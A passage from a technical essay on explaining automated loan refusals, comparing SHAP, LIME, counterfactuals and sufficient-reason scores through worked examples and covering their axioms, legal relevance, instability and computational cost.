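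This is a good answer to the objection about features that move together, but it requires knowing the causes. If the applicant saves 10% of the raise instead of 30%, the balance reaches only $26,000 and the total only $215,000, so the lender refuses again. The cruder advice to earn $100,000 would have worked in either case. Wachter and colleagues left causal models out partly because an accurate one is so difficult to build and explain to the public. They also wanted counterfactuals to help people check their data for errors. If a clerk mistypes A's income, nothing else in the file changes, so for that purpose it makes sense to vary one item and hold the rest constant.

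Causal advice may also raise a fairness problem. According to *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), the actions open to people may differ between groups once a program takes causes into account, which makes it much harder to offer everyone equally good recourse.

### Ruling out impossible cases

Explanation scores need similar restrictions, because they too depend on hypothetical applicants, some of whom could not exist. Bertossi's examples are a child under six with a PhD and a person with no occupation who has an income from work. A score that includes such people partly reflects how the classifier handles cases that will never occur.

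One solution is to write the restrictions as logical rules. Bertossi uses answer-set programming, in which the programmer states conditions and the software finds every solution that satisfies them. The program contains the classifier, the original case, a rule that allows values to change, and a rule that stops the changes once the decision is different. His example is a decision tree for whether to play tennis. On a sunny day with normal humidity and a weak wind, the answer is yes. The software finds that either high humidity or rain with a strong wind would change the answer to no.

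If rain and strong wind never occur together in that region, adding one line that forbids the combination removes the second counterfactual. Another kind of line, called a weak constraint, makes the software favor solutions with the fewest changes. The main practical benefit is that a bank's staff could add or remove such conditions without rewriting the search itself, which they would probably have to do with an ordinary program.

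For A, the useful line would forbid changes to payment history. Income and guarantor would keep their responsibility of 1/2, but history would fall to 0 because no permitted change involves it. That suits an applicant who wants advice, but not one who wants to know what counted against the application, because the explanation now omits the missed payment, which did count. Barocas and colleagues make the same point about characteristics such as race, which people can't change and most need to know about.

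In the other solution, Bertossi gives every impossible combination a probability of zero and scales up the rest so that they still add up to 1. Suppose nobody will act as guarantor for a person with an insufficient income. This leaves six of the eight kinds of applicant, and the bank approves three of them. Repeating the SHAP calculation gives −19/72 for income, −10/72 for the guarantor and −7/72 for history, which add up to −1/2. The missing guarantor now counts for more than the payment history, although neither A's application nor the bank's rule has changed. Under this restriction, responsibility stays at 1/2 for each feature.

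### The answers side by side

| Method | Income | History | Guarantor | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | −5/24 | −2/24 | −2/24 | Income first, others tied |
| SHAP, if low earners never have guarantors | −19/72 | −7/72 | −10/72 | Income, guarantor, history |
| LIME, counting all eight kinds of applicant equally | 3/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | Income first, others tied |
| Resp, simple version | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | All tied |
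| Resp, if history can't change | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | Income and guarantor tied, history irrelevant |
| Deegan-Packel shares | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | Income first, others tied |
| Holler-Packel | 1 | 1 | 1 | All tied |
| Smallest counterfactuals | In both | In one | In one | No ranking |

None of these rows contains a mistake. No feature ranks above income in any row, so A can be fairly confident that income mattered. The methods differ on whether it mattered more than the other features, and the two rows with restrictions differ from the rest on payment history. SHAP and the Deegan-Packel index both rank income first, but one makes it two and a half times as important as a clean history and the other only twice, so the proportions depend on the method even where the rankings match.

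A bank could therefore tell A that income counted most, that all three features counted equally, or that payment history played no part, and cite a published method to support each statement. The third statement would be the most harmful if the missed payment was a clerical error, because A would have no reason to check the payment record. Counterfactuals give the bank less freedom to choose its explanation, since anyone can test them by submitting the altered application, but the bank could still send only the one that leaves out payment history.

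## Which properties an explanation score should satisfy

One way to choose between the conflicting scores for Applicant A's refusal is to agree on the properties a score should have, then look for a score that has them. The Shapley value owes much of its reputation to being the only rule that satisfies a certain short list of such properties. But Shapley was writing about games, and Bertossi raises the open question of whether explanations need a different list.

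### Four conditions that leave one solution

The conditions apply to a game, which is a rule for what each set of players earns. The usual list is:

- Efficiency: the scores add up to what all the players earn together, minus anything the game pays when nobody takes part.
- Symmetry: two players who add the same amount to every set of other players get the same score.
- Null player: a player who adds nothing to any set gets 0.
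- Additivity: if we add two games together, each player's score in the combined game is the sum of their scores in the separate games.

The flag on 3 Canal Street shows why these conditions leave only one solution. The flag came from a residence record, r, and two job records, j1 and j2. The residence record and either job record were enough to produce it.

We start with a simpler kind of game, in which one team earns 1 if all its members are present and 0 otherwise. Players outside the team add nothing, so they get 0. The members are interchangeable, so they get equal scores, and by efficiency those scores add up to 1. Each member therefore gets 1/2 in a team of two and 1/3 in a team of three.

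The Canal Street flag is a combination of three such games. We add the game for the team {r, j1} to the game for {r, j2}, then subtract the game for {r, j1, j2} so that the flag doesn't count twice when all three records are present. By additivity, we can combine the scores in the same way:

- r: 1/2 + 1/2 − 1/3 = 2/3
- j1 and j2: 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6 each

These are the Shapley values we get by averaging over all orders of arrival. Every game breaks down into team games in exactly one way if each team can earn any amount, positive or negative, so the same steps fix every player's score in every game.

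### What use the conditions are to an applicant

The null player condition is the easiest to defend, because the bank's letter shouldn't give a feature as a reason for a refusal if it played no part in it. Symmetry is also reasonable for a letter that describes what the classifier did, but less so for one that gives advice. A's payment history and missing guarantor play the same part in the bank's rule, but A can look for a guarantor and can't undo a missed payment.

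Efficiency makes sense for dividing money, because whatever one player takes is no longer there for the others. But a decision can have more than one full explanation. A's low income fully explains the refusal, and so do the poor history and missing guarantor together. If these reasons have to share a fixed total, each one seems to count for less because the other exists. One practical benefit of efficiency is that if a bank prints only four of its 200 scores, a reader who knows the total can work out what the omitted scores add up to.

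Additivity suits business partners who run two ventures and want their total shares to be the same whether they divide the profits separately or together. It also helps programmers working with classifiers that average the outputs of many small decision trees, because the SHAP scores for such a classifier are the averages of the scores for its trees. Additivity has no obvious benefit for an applicant, however.

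Dropping additivity does not rule out the Shapley value, because it is also the only rule that satisfies efficiency, symmetry and monotonicity, according to *Inferring feature importance with uncertainties with application to large genotype data*. Monotonicity means that if a player adds at least as much to every set in one game as in another, their score is at least as high in the first, which is a sensible requirement for an explanation. Efficiency is on both lists, so it is the condition critics most need to challenge.

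Both lists also assume that the game, the rule that assigns a number to each set of feature values, has already been chosen. In SHAP, that number is the average decision among people who share those values, and the most serious objection to SHAP concerns this choice.

### Applicant B and the relevance objection

Applicant B has an insufficient income, a clean payment history and no guarantor. The bank refuses B, as it refuses everyone with an insufficient income. If all eight kinds of applicant are equally common, the approval rates that SHAP uses are:

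| Features fixed at B's values | Approval rate |
|---|---|
| None | 3/8 |
| History | 1/2 |
| Guarantor | 1/4 |
| History and guarantor | 1/2 |
| Income, alone or with others | 0 |

Averaging over the six orders gives −10/24 for income, +2/24 for history and −1/24 for the missing guarantor. The guarantor's score comes from the two orders in which we fix that feature first, which lowers the approval rate from 3/8 to 1/4. In the other four orders, fixing it doesn't change the rate.

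The low income is the only sufficient reason for B's refusal. A guarantor would not have helped B, and with a sufficient income B would not have needed one. But if the refusal letter reported the SHAP scores, B would read that the missing guarantor counted slightly against the application and might waste time looking for one. The scores also make B's low income look twice as important as A's, which scored −5/24, although a low income guarantees refusal in both cases.

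Huang and Marques-Silva first raised this kind of objection in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023). They call a feature relevant if it belongs to at least one sufficient reason for the decision, and irrelevant otherwise. They argue that a feature should score 0 exactly when it is irrelevant, and that SHAP can give nonzero scores to irrelevant features and a score of 0 to relevant ones.

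*Explainability is NOT a Game* (Marques-Silva and Huang, 2023) gives an example in which an irrelevant feature gets the largest score. The classifier has four features with values 0 or 1, and its output is 1 only if the first feature is 0 and exactly one of the other three is 1. When all four features are 0, the output is 0, and the last three zeros guarantee that output whatever the first feature is. SHAP nevertheless gives the first feature 0.17 and each of the others −0.12.

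The opposite failure, a score of 0 for a feature that matters, can occur in an even smaller model. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *Towards trustable SHAP scores*, use one with two features:

| First feature | Second feature | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1/2 |
| 0 | 1 | 3/2 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

For a case in the last row, the first feature alone determines the output. Yet its SHAP score is 0, while the second feature, which makes no difference, gets 1/4. The first feature scores 0 because fixing it before the second raises the average output from 3/4 to 1, fixing it after the second lowers the average from 5/4 to 1, and these two effects cancel out.

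#### How often it happens

Marques-Silva and Huang checked all 65,534 classifiers that have four yes-or-no features and don't always give the same answer. In 61.7% of them, an irrelevant feature had a larger absolute score than a relevant one for at least one of the 16 possible inputs. In 11.9%, a relevant feature scored 0 for at least one input. Across all classifiers and inputs, the first problem occurs about 10% of the time and the second about 4%. Most of these classifiers also follow rules that no bank would use.

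Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI*, therefore looked at more realistic classifiers, including a published decision tree for diagnosing meningitis. In that tree, an irrelevant feature outscored a relevant one for 151 of the 768 possible patients, or 19.7%. For one patient, living in an urban area scored 0 even though it was part of a sufficient reason, along with age, seizures and headache. In five classifiers built from public datasets, an irrelevant feature outscored a relevant one in between 11.5% and 33.3% of the cases tested. These figures all treat every possible input as equally likely, as our loan example does, so the rates among real patients or borrowers could be very different.

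#### Two meanings of influence

SHAP's score can be defended as the correct answer to a different question, namely how much an item changes the estimated chance of approval on average. Suppose a loan officer reads B's file one item at a time and updates that estimate. The missing guarantor lowers the estimate if the officer reads it first, but changes nothing once the officer knows B's income or payment history. Averaged over all reading orders, it lowers the estimate by 1/24, which is the change that SHAP's score measures.

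Huang and Marques-Silva reject this reply. They doubt that giving such scores any particular meaning could keep them from misleading people. They also point to a much-cited 2010 paper by Štrumbelj and Kononenko, which justified using Shapley values for explanation on the grounds that a feature with "no influence on the prediction" gets a contribution of 0.

They go too far in suggesting that the scores have no usable meaning, since the loan officer's question is clear. But they are right about how people will read the scores. An applicant who asks why the bank refused a loan wants to know what the refusal depended on, and B's refusal depended only on income. SHAP satisfies the null player condition only in the game it defines, where a missing guarantor is not a null player because it changes an average.

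The same ambiguity affects the legal ratings. Sovrano and colleagues gave SHAP 5 out of 5 for including only features that genuinely influence the output, provided its values are exact. That rating is defensible if "influence" means an effect on the average. If it means that the decision depended on the feature, B is a counterexample, and the values in B's case are exact. The second meaning fits the law better. Article 86 of the AI Act requires an explanation of the main elements of "the decision taken", and the GDPR covers the procedure "actually applied" to the person. How the classifier treats people on average is useful background, but neither law requires it in those words.

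### Corrected scores

The critics have not given up on Shapley's rule. Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025), in *The Explanation Game*, argue that it can stay if the game changes. The main replacement, from the 2024 paper by the same three researchers, is simple:

v(S) = 1 if fixing the features in S at the applicant's values guarantees the decision, and 0 otherwise

In B's case, a set has value 1 exactly when it contains income, so income scores 1 and the other two features score 0. In A's case, a set has value 1 if it contains income or both of the other features. Income completes the guarantee in four of the six orders, so it scores 2/3, while history and guarantor score 1/6 each.

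A's numbers are the same as those for the three records at Canal Street. Létoffé and colleagues also define a game in which a set has value 1 if changing its features could reverse the decision, and they prove that both games give the same scores. Reversing A's refusal requires changing income and either history or guarantor, just as the flag requires r and either job record, so the numbers match.

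They want a corrected score to have three properties. It should be 0 for irrelevant features and only for them. It should not depend on which numbers stand for the possible outcomes. And it should work when the outcomes have no numerical order, such as a choice between types of account. SHAP has none of these properties. For example, suppose a bank codes a refusal as 0, a referral to a loan officer as 1 and an approval as 2. If it recodes an approval as 10, the SHAP scores can change even though no applicant's outcome does.

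A milder correction keeps the averages but counts only whether an outcome is the same as the applicant's. On six small decision trees with more than two outcomes, SHAP ranked an irrelevant feature above a relevant one 43 times, and the milder version never did. However, it does not help A or B, because when a bank only approves or refuses, the corrected scores are either the same as the SHAP scores or the same with their signs reversed.

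Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, compared SHAP with nuSHAP, a program that estimates the fully corrected scores. On a scale from 0 to 1, average agreement between the two on the most important features ranged from 0 to 0.84 across the 11 datasets. The researchers conclude that there is essentially no correlation, which is fair for most of the datasets but exaggerated for the two where agreement averaged 0.84 and about 0.7. For complicated classifiers, nuSHAP checks a guarantee only against a sample of cases, so a feature it treats as irrelevant might matter for an applicant outside the sample.

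The corrected scores have drawbacks too. They are never negative, so B would no longer learn that a clean payment history helps. They also depend on strict guarantees. Suppose a bank's classifier refuses everyone with a low income, except for one combination of 50 other features that no real applicant has. A low income alone would then no longer guarantee a refusal, and some of those features would become relevant. Such an exception would barely change the SHAP scores, which is an advantage here. A bank that uses corrected scores therefore needs to exclude impossible combinations of features before computing them.

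### What attributions can't reveal

Other researchers have looked for limits that apply to whole families of scores. The best-known result, in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) by Bilodeau and colleagues, covers attribution methods (those that give each feature a score) that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output for this person and its average output, which is SHAP's version of efficiency. It is linear if, for a model that is a sum of parts, each feature's score is the sum of its scores for the parts, which is a form of additivity. SHAP meets both conditions.

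Bilodeau and colleagues prove that using the scores to infer how a model would behave if a feature changed can be no better than random guessing. Their result holds for moderately rich classes of models, which easily include neural networks.

A model that uses only income shows the problem. Suppose its average output is 0.5 and its output for one applicant is 0.3. Completeness then forces the score for income to be −0.2, the difference between them. But in some models with those two numbers, earning £5,000 more would raise the applicant's output, and in others it would lower it. The score is −0.2 in all of them, so the applicant can't use it to work out which kind of model the bank has. Linearity extends the problem to models that add up a separate part for each feature.

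In the Dun & Bradstreet judgment, the Court of Justice suggested telling people how far a variation in their data would have changed the result. A bank can't safely work that out from SHAP scores. It can instead run the altered application through its classifier, the kind of direct query that Bilodeau and colleagues favour.

The theorem doesn't apply to models known to be linear, which respond to a change in the same way everywhere. It also doesn't cover questions about extremely small changes, or methods that are not complete and linear, such as sufficient reasons and counterfactuals. And it shows that inference can fail, not that it fails for every model. For example, if a bank has built its classifier so that a higher income never hurts, an applicant already knows the direction of the effect, though not whether a given raise would be enough.

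*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) argues that scores for individual features can fail even for very simple functions if the features include a single correlated group, meaning features that tend to rise and fall together. It proposes scoring groups of features instead. A bank might give one score to income and existing debts together, which would avoid dividing the score arbitrarily between them. But an applicant whose debt figure was wrong would have less reason to check that figure in particular.

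#### Rankings that change when a bank retrains its model

Correlated features cause a different problem when a bank trains its model again. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that no ranking of such features can be faithful, stable and complete. Here "faithful" means that the ranking matches the model, "stable" means that it survives retraining, and "complete" means that it puts every pair of features in order. (Bilodeau and colleagues use "complete" in a different sense.)

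The proof starts from two features that carry nearly the same information. One training run may produce a model that relies more on the first, and the next run an equally good model that relies more on the second. A ranking that follows each model will then change between runs, while a fixed ranking will be wrong about one of the models. The only other choice is to rank the two features as tied, which gives up completeness. A computer proof checker has verified the result.

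One study gives a credit example with two features, income and the ratio of debt to income. Over 20 training runs on the same data, SHAP could rank income first about half the time. The study found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. It recommends averaging SHAP scores over at least 25 models and reporting a tie where the models disagree.

That is good advice for a bank that wants to know which features matter for predicting default. It is less suitable for a refusal letter, because the theorem is about a model's global ranking and A is asking about one decision. A bank that used one model to refuse A and averaged 25 models to explain the refusal would also be describing a procedure it had not "actually applied". A needs an explanation that is faithful to the model that made the decision, even if next year's model would give a different explanation. The disagreement between models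 could still help A, because Freiesleben and colleagues count it as evidence for reversing a decision.

### Lists built on sufficient reasons

Biradar and colleagues proposed new sets of conditions for scores that combine sufficient reasons. All their scores satisfy symmetry and give 0 to any feature that is in no sufficient reason, so B's missing guarantor would get 0 under each of them.

Two of the scores, the Deegan-Packel and Holler-Packel indices, also share a monotonicity condition. If a feature keeps all its sufficient reasons and gains new ones, its score must not fall. The properties required of the two indices differ only in their version of efficiency, the condition that sets what the scores add up to. Deegan-Packel scores add up to the number of sufficient reasons, which is 2 for A. Holler-Packel counts each reason once for every feature in it, so A's total is 3.

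This small difference is why Deegan-Packel puts A's income first and Holler-Packel gives a three-way tie. The choice between the two explanations therefore depends on what the total should be, and an applicant is unlikely to have a view on that.

It might seem natural to make the scores always add up to 1, so that people could read them as shares. Biradar and colleagues prove that no score can do this and also meet the other three conditions. Three applicants to our bank are enough to see why:

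1. B's only sufficient reason is income, so income must score 1.
2. An applicant with a sufficient income but no clean history or guarantor has one sufficient reason, which contains history and guarantor. By symmetry, each scores 1/2.
3. A has both of these reasons. Each feature is in the same reasons as before, so monotonicity requires the same scores, and 1 + 1/2 + 1/2 is 2.

A bank can still divide the scores by their total to get percentages. But income's share would then fall from 100% for B to 50% for A, the same odd effect that efficiency has in SHAP.

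The Responsibility index, which depends only on the smallest sufficient reason containing a feature, needs a different list of properties. A feature in a smaller reason must score at least as high as one in a larger reason. A feature that is a sufficient reason by itself, and is in no others, must score 1. If we merge several relevant features into one, the merged feature must not score more than their combined score.

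Each list of conditions leads to exactly one score, but a bank still has to choose a list. Mathematics alone can't justify that choice, and the legal duties are an obvious place to look for reasons.

### Properties that follow from the legal duties

None of the laws names a property of explanation scores, but four candidates fit their purposes well.

| Property | What it requires | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|
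| Relevance | A feature scores 0 if the decision did not depend on it, and only then | The GDPR's procedure "actually applied"; the US duty to describe the factors actually scored |
| Agreement with counterfactuals | A high score goes to features whose change would help reverse the decision | The "variation" suggested in Dun & Bradstreet; the right to contest |
| Stability | Identical cases get identical scores and, on a stricter reading, similar cases get similar ones | The need for explanations that a layperson can rely on |
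| Independence from encoding | Scores don't depend on how the bank stores or labels its data | The duty to explain the decision itself |

The first two are compatible, because Huang and Marques-Silva proved that a feature belongs to some sufficient reason exactly when it belongs to some minimal set of features whose change would reverse the decision. A score that respects relevance therefore gives 0 to exactly the features that appear in no such counterfactual.

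*Explainable AI needs formalization* defines relevance differently. Under its statistical test, a feature should count as important only if it is associated with the outcome the model is meant to predict. SHAP, LIME and counterfactuals all fail this test. Suppose a bank estimates income as the money paid into an account minus transfers from the applicant's other accounts. The transfers may have no connection with repaying loans, but the classifier needs them to get the income right. A refused applicant is entitled to hear about them, because a mistake in the transfer figure could have caused the refusal. The statistical test is better suited to checking whether someone has misread the scores as a list of features that predict default.

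#### Where the properties conflict

Relevance conflicts with the stricter version of stability. Suppose the bank calls a payment history clean if it contains at most two missed payments, and A and B are identical except that A has missed three payments and B two. A's missing guarantor is relevant and gets a corrected score of 1/6, while B's is irrelevant and gets 0. Income's score is 2/3 for A and 1 for B. These are big changes for one missed payment, but they accurately reflect the bank's sharp cutoff, which a smoother explanation would hide. Fresz and colleagues read the GDPR as requiring the same explanation only for identical cases, which avoids this conflict. Sovrano and colleagues read Article 86 more strictly, and under that reading accuracy should take priority.

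Agreement with counterfactuals also conflicts with the stricter version. For example, suppose a lender offers loans of up to two years or of at least six years, and applicants can change the length they ask for by no more than two years. Someone who asks for slightly less than four years has to shorten the loan, and someone who asks for slightly more has to lengthen it. A score that points in the right direction must be clearly negative for the first applicant and clearly positive for the second, although their requests are almost the same. A score that changed gradually would have to pass through 0 near four years, where it wouldn't show whether to shorten or lengthen the loan.

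Independence from encoding is the hardest to achieve, because it conflicts with symmetry. Suppose the bank's form combines payment history and guarantor in a single field called "security", with four possible values. The bank's rule and its decisions stay the same. A now has two features, and each is enough to guarantee the refusal:

| Score | Income, history, guarantor | Income, security |
|---|---|---|
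| SHAP | −5/24, −2/24, −2/24 | −3/16, −3/16 |
| Corrected Shapley score | 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 | 1/2, 1/2 |
| Deegan-Packel | 1, 1/2, 1/2 | 1, 1 |
| Responsibility index | 1, 1/2, 1/2 | 1, 1 |

All four scores rank income first when the form has three fields, but give a tie when it has two. Symmetry requires the tie because the two fields play the same role. The last two scores do better in one respect, since they give security exactly the sum of the scores for history and guarantor. But a bank that didn't want income ranked first could still avoid it by redesigning the form.

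Counterfactuals depend less on the layout of the form. The layout can affect which counterfactual counts as the smallest, because that depends on the number of fields changed, but it doesn't affect which altered applications the bank would approve. With either form, A would get the loan with a sufficient income and a guarantor.

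## Why scores differ, and what they cost to compute

Two analysts can explain the same refusal with different scores even if neither makes a mistake. They may compare the applicant with different people, use different methods, draw different random samples, or explain different versions of the model. Exact calculation would remove the differences caused by sampling, but it takes too long for many classifiers.

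### The reference population

SHAP compares Applicant A with a reference population. Most of the examples so far have assumed that this population contains all eight kinds of applicant in equal numbers. Suppose instead that 90% of people have a clean payment history and 10% have a guarantor, while half still have a sufficient income. The bank's rule, A's three values and the refusal stay the same.

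The average approval rate is now 0.5 × (1 − 0.1 × 0.9) = 0.455. If we first set everyone's history to poor, like A's, the rate falls to 0.05, because only people with both a sufficient income and a guarantor would still get a loan. If we instead start by removing everyone's guarantor, it falls only to 0.45, since most people without a guarantor have a clean history. Averaging each feature's changes over all six orders gives −0.235 for income, −0.21 for history and −0.01 for the guarantor.

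History and guarantor had equal scores before, but history's score is now 21 times as large because A's poor history is unusual in this population and having no guarantor is normal. A guarantor would still help A just as much as before, since a guarantor and a sufficient income together secure the loan. A bank that sent A the new scores would draw attention away from finding a guarantor, which is probably the easier remedy. The counterfactuals and the simple responsibility scores do not change, because they don't depend on how common each value is.

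*TrustyAI Explainability Toolkit* (2021), which presents an open-source explanation library, describes all SHAP values as implicit comparisons with the reference data. *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* (2021) concludes that we should choose those data to fit the question. If A wants to know why a colleague with a sufficient income, a clean history and no guarantor got a loan, the reference population can be that colleague alone. Income and history then score −1/2 each, and the guarantor scores 0. If A asks instead about a neighbour who got a loan with a poor history and a guarantor, history scores 0 and the guarantor −1/2.

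According to *RelShap* (2026), using the training data or the full dataset as reference data makes a negligible difference as long as the two have similar distributions. The choice of reference data matters when the candidate populations differ, as with the two comparison groups that Regulation B accepts.

#### Features that go together

Scores also depend on how a program handles correlated features. Suppose everyone with a sufficient income has a clean history, everyone else has a poor one, and half of each group has a guarantor. To measure the effect of A's poor history, the program can keep that value and copy the other two from randomly chosen people. Half of the resulting applicants have a sufficient income and a poor history, a combination that doesn't exist in this population. The program can instead use only real people with a poor history, all of whom have low incomes. The approval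 rate is 1/4 with the first approach and 0 with the second.

| Reference population | Income | History | Guarantor |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eight kinds equally common | −0.208 | −0.083 | −0.083 |
| 90% clean history, 10% guarantor | −0.235 | −0.210 | −0.010 |
| The colleague | −0.500 | −0.500 | 0 |
| The neighbour | −0.500 | 0 | −0.500 |
| Income and history always match, mixed applicants allowed | −0.292 | −0.167 | −0.042 |
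| Income and history always match, real combinations only | −0.250 | −0.250 | 0 |

Researchers call the first approach interventional and the second conditional. Sarpong and Commey (2026) point out in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that the two agree only when all the features are independent. Features are rarely independent in lending, where age, time as a customer and account balance tend to rise together.

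The conditional approach can give a score to a feature that the classifier never uses, which is a serious drawback for legal explanations. If the bank's classifier checked only income, history would still score −0.25 in this population, the same as income, because a poor history reveals a low income. The interventional approach would give history 0. It therefore better fits the GDPR's procedure "actually applied", and Sarpong and Commey recommend it as the default for data in tables. But its scores partly depend on how the classifier treats combinations of features that no real person has.

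### Different methods on the same decision

*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) studies how much popular explanation methods disagree, starting with interviews of 25 data scientists at US technology and finance companies. Twenty-two almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. They cared about which features ranked highest, in what order, and whether each counted for or against the result. All but one thought the raw numbers from different methods were not comparable. One had seen two explanations of the same loan denial, one treating bankruptcy as a reason for the denial and the other as a reason against it.

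Krishna and colleagues turned these concerns into six measures. Four compare the top features on two lists: the share that appear on both, the share in the same position, the share with the same sign, and the share with the same position and sign. For example, if one method's top three are income, history and guarantor, and another's are income, guarantor and age, the lists share two features out of three, but only income is in the same position. The other two measures compare how the lists order a chosen set of features.

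They then applied six methods to models trained on data about criminal defendants, German loan applicants, news articles and images. The methods were LIME, KernelSHAP (a sampling version of SHAP), and four gradient-based methods, which measure how the output responds to tiny changes in the input. For a neural network that assessed defendants, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders for multiple defendants. Disagreement was generally stronger for the loan applicants, perhaps because their data had 20 features instead of 7. For news articles, most pairs put fewer than a tenth of the top words in the same position. LIME and KernelSHAP agreed well on images, with a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 means identical rankings.

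Some of the milder results are weaker evidence of agreement than they seem. The comparison for defendants used the top five of seven features, so any two top-five lists had to share at least three.

In a second study, 25 people saw pairs of conflicting explanations and could choose which to rely on. They chose KernelSHAP in 67% of the disagreements that involved it, and the least popular method in 7%. The most common reasons were the method's theory or publication date (33%), a better match with the person's intuition (32%), and a habit of using LIME and SHAP for tabular data (23%). None of these reasons shows which explanation is accurate. Relying on intuition is especially risky, because an accurate explanation of a classifier with a strange rule would look wrong.

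Fourteen participants had encountered such disagreements in their work. Seven used a personal rule of thumb, five had no way to resolve them, and two used a measure such as faithfulness. The study's finding that 86% of practitioners use arbitrary rules or don't know what to do therefore refers to 12 of these 14 people.

*Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) found a similar pattern in credit data. SHAP and LIME shared eight of their top ten features overall but ranked them differently. LIME's top feature, home ownership, was eleventh under SHAP. A bank that printed four reasons could easily print different ones depending on the method.

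Sarpong and Commey object that many reported disagreements are between methods that compute different things and so shouldn't be expected to agree. They advise analysts to check that both methods explain the same output, use the same features and reference data, and have small approximation errors before calling a difference a disagreement. This is good advice for analysts, but applicants can't follow it if the bank sends them only one method's result.

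### Different runs of the same method

LIME makes its altered copies at random, KernelSHAP usually samples combinations of features and members of the reference population, and many counterfactual searches start from random points. Running the same program twice on the same decision can therefore produce different explanations.

In an example from *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a classifier rejects Alice's loan application. With the same model, data and decision, one run of SHAP gives her credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration as the top three features, while another gives her savings, checking account and credit history.

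They ran SHAP five times for each person, each time with 100 people as the reference population, a size common in SHAP's own tutorials. For one neural network trained on the public credit dataset Give Me Some Credit, the top feature differed in 42.9% of the pairs of runs. Choosing the 100 people more carefully reduced this to 32.0%. But on a smaller German credit dataset, the usual top feature ranked first in about 96% of runs. Alice's example comes from the German data, so it is an extreme case.

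The scores changed very little between runs, but when several features have nearly equal scores, even a tiny change can reorder them. A statement like "your main reason was X" is therefore less stable than the scores it is based on. A confident prediction did not guarantee a stable ranking either.

Patel (2026) found less worrying results in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, which explained a model's income predictions for 120 people in US census data. LIME's score for age varied about five times as much between runs as KernelSHAP's, but the top three features typically stayed the same under both methods. Patel then replaced exact ages with the midpoints of age bands, without retraining the model. This typically changed KernelSHAP's score for age by 2.4 to 59 times its normal variation between runs, depending on the bands. The top three features again typically stayed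 the same, and at most 5.8% of predictions changed. A bank might not notice such a change if it prints only a short list of reasons, but it would if it prints percentages.

#### Making the results steadier

*An empirical study of the effect of background data size* (2022) found that using more reference people made feature rankings steadier, though the rankings of moderately important features were still less reliable than those of the most and least important. It tested only one model on one dataset.

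Some programs instead summarise the reference population as a few typical people, which gives the same result on every run but changes the population. On the Give Me Some Credit data, Hwang and colleagues found that the top three features based on such a summary differed substantially from those based on the full training data in 78% to 90% of comparisons. Fixing the random seed, the number that determines a program's random choices, makes an explanation repeatable but no more accurate, because a different feature might still have ranked first with another seed.

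Hwang and colleagues recommend running SHAP several times and reporting how much the results vary. This is slow for a whole dataset, since one run for 9,000 people took about 24 hours on a single graphics processor. But that is about 10 seconds per person, so a bank could make five runs for one refused applicant in under a minute.

### Equally good models

A bank can usually train many models that are about equally accurate, and these may refuse the same applicant for different reasons. In the population where income and history always match, a model that checks only income and a model that checks only history make the same decision about everyone, and both refuse A. The interventional version of SHAP gives −0.5 to income for the first model and −0.5 to history for the second. The conditional version gives each feature −0.25 for both models, so A could not tell from the scores which model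 the bank used.

Caraker and colleagues measured this effect by training 50 models on the same breast cancer data. They looked at pairs of closely correlated measurements, such as a tumour's perimeter and area, whose SHAP rankings other studies had published as if they were stable. The two measurements swapped order between models in 28% to 48% of comparisons, depending on the pair. At 48%, the published order is barely more informative than a random one. However, these are global rankings, and most pairs of features are less closely correlated.

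Hwang and colleagues compared how much individual explanations changed when they retrained the model and when they reran SHAP. Retraining generally changed explanations more on datasets with fewer than 1,000 people, and rerunning SHAP changed them more on those with about 45,000. A small lender would therefore gain less from extra SHAP samples than a large one.

Explanations of different models sometimes agree. In *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026), LIME ranked the same feature first for nearly every wine in a test set, whichever of 27 similarly good models it was explaining. SHAP's explanations varied more between models, so part of the agreement may come from LIME's simple formula, which can miss differences between models.

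An applicant is entitled to reasons based on the model the bank used for the decision, so the bank can't reconstruct the explanation later from a retrained model.

### What exact answers cost

A brute-force SHAP calculation goes through every combination of features, which means 8 for A and more than a billion for a model with 30 features. Whether there is a faster method depends on the model.

Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues (2020) prove in *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* that if the features are independent, calculating SHAP scores is as hard as calculating the model's average output. The scores add up to the model's output for the applicant minus its average output, so anyone who has the scores can work out the average. To get the scores from averages, they calculate the average repeatedly with slightly different feature probabilities, then solve a set of equations.

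The average is easy to calculate for linear regression and decision trees. Calculating it is #P-hard for logistic regression and a common type of neural network, and so probably impractical when those models are large. The result for logistic regression is surprising because the model is simple and widely used in credit scoring. The difficulty comes from the last step, which turns a weighted sum into a probability. A bank can avoid this difficulty by explaining the sum instead of the probability, but its scores will then be in points rather than percentages.

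In *On the Complexity of SHAP-Score-Based Explanations*, Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2021) show how to compute SHAP scores efficiently for a large class of classifiers, again assuming independent features. These classifiers are logical circuits in which the two sides of every AND share no features and the two sides of every OR are never both true. The bank's rule breaks the second condition, since an applicant can have both a clean history and a guarantor. But we can rewrite it as "sufficient income AND (clean history OR (no clean history AND guarantor))". We can then compute the average approval rate by multiplying at each AND and adding at each OR: 1/2 × (1/2 + 1/2 × 1/2) = 3/8. Decision trees always have such a form, but other classifiers may become enormous when rewritten this way.

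Correlations between features make SHAP scores harder to compute. Van den Broeck and colleagues show that computing conditional SHAP scores from a table of data is #P-hard, even for decision trees. A well-known fast algorithm for trees therefore probably cannot be corrected to compute these scores exactly and stay fast. Interventional scores for trees can still be computed efficiently.

#### Counterfactuals

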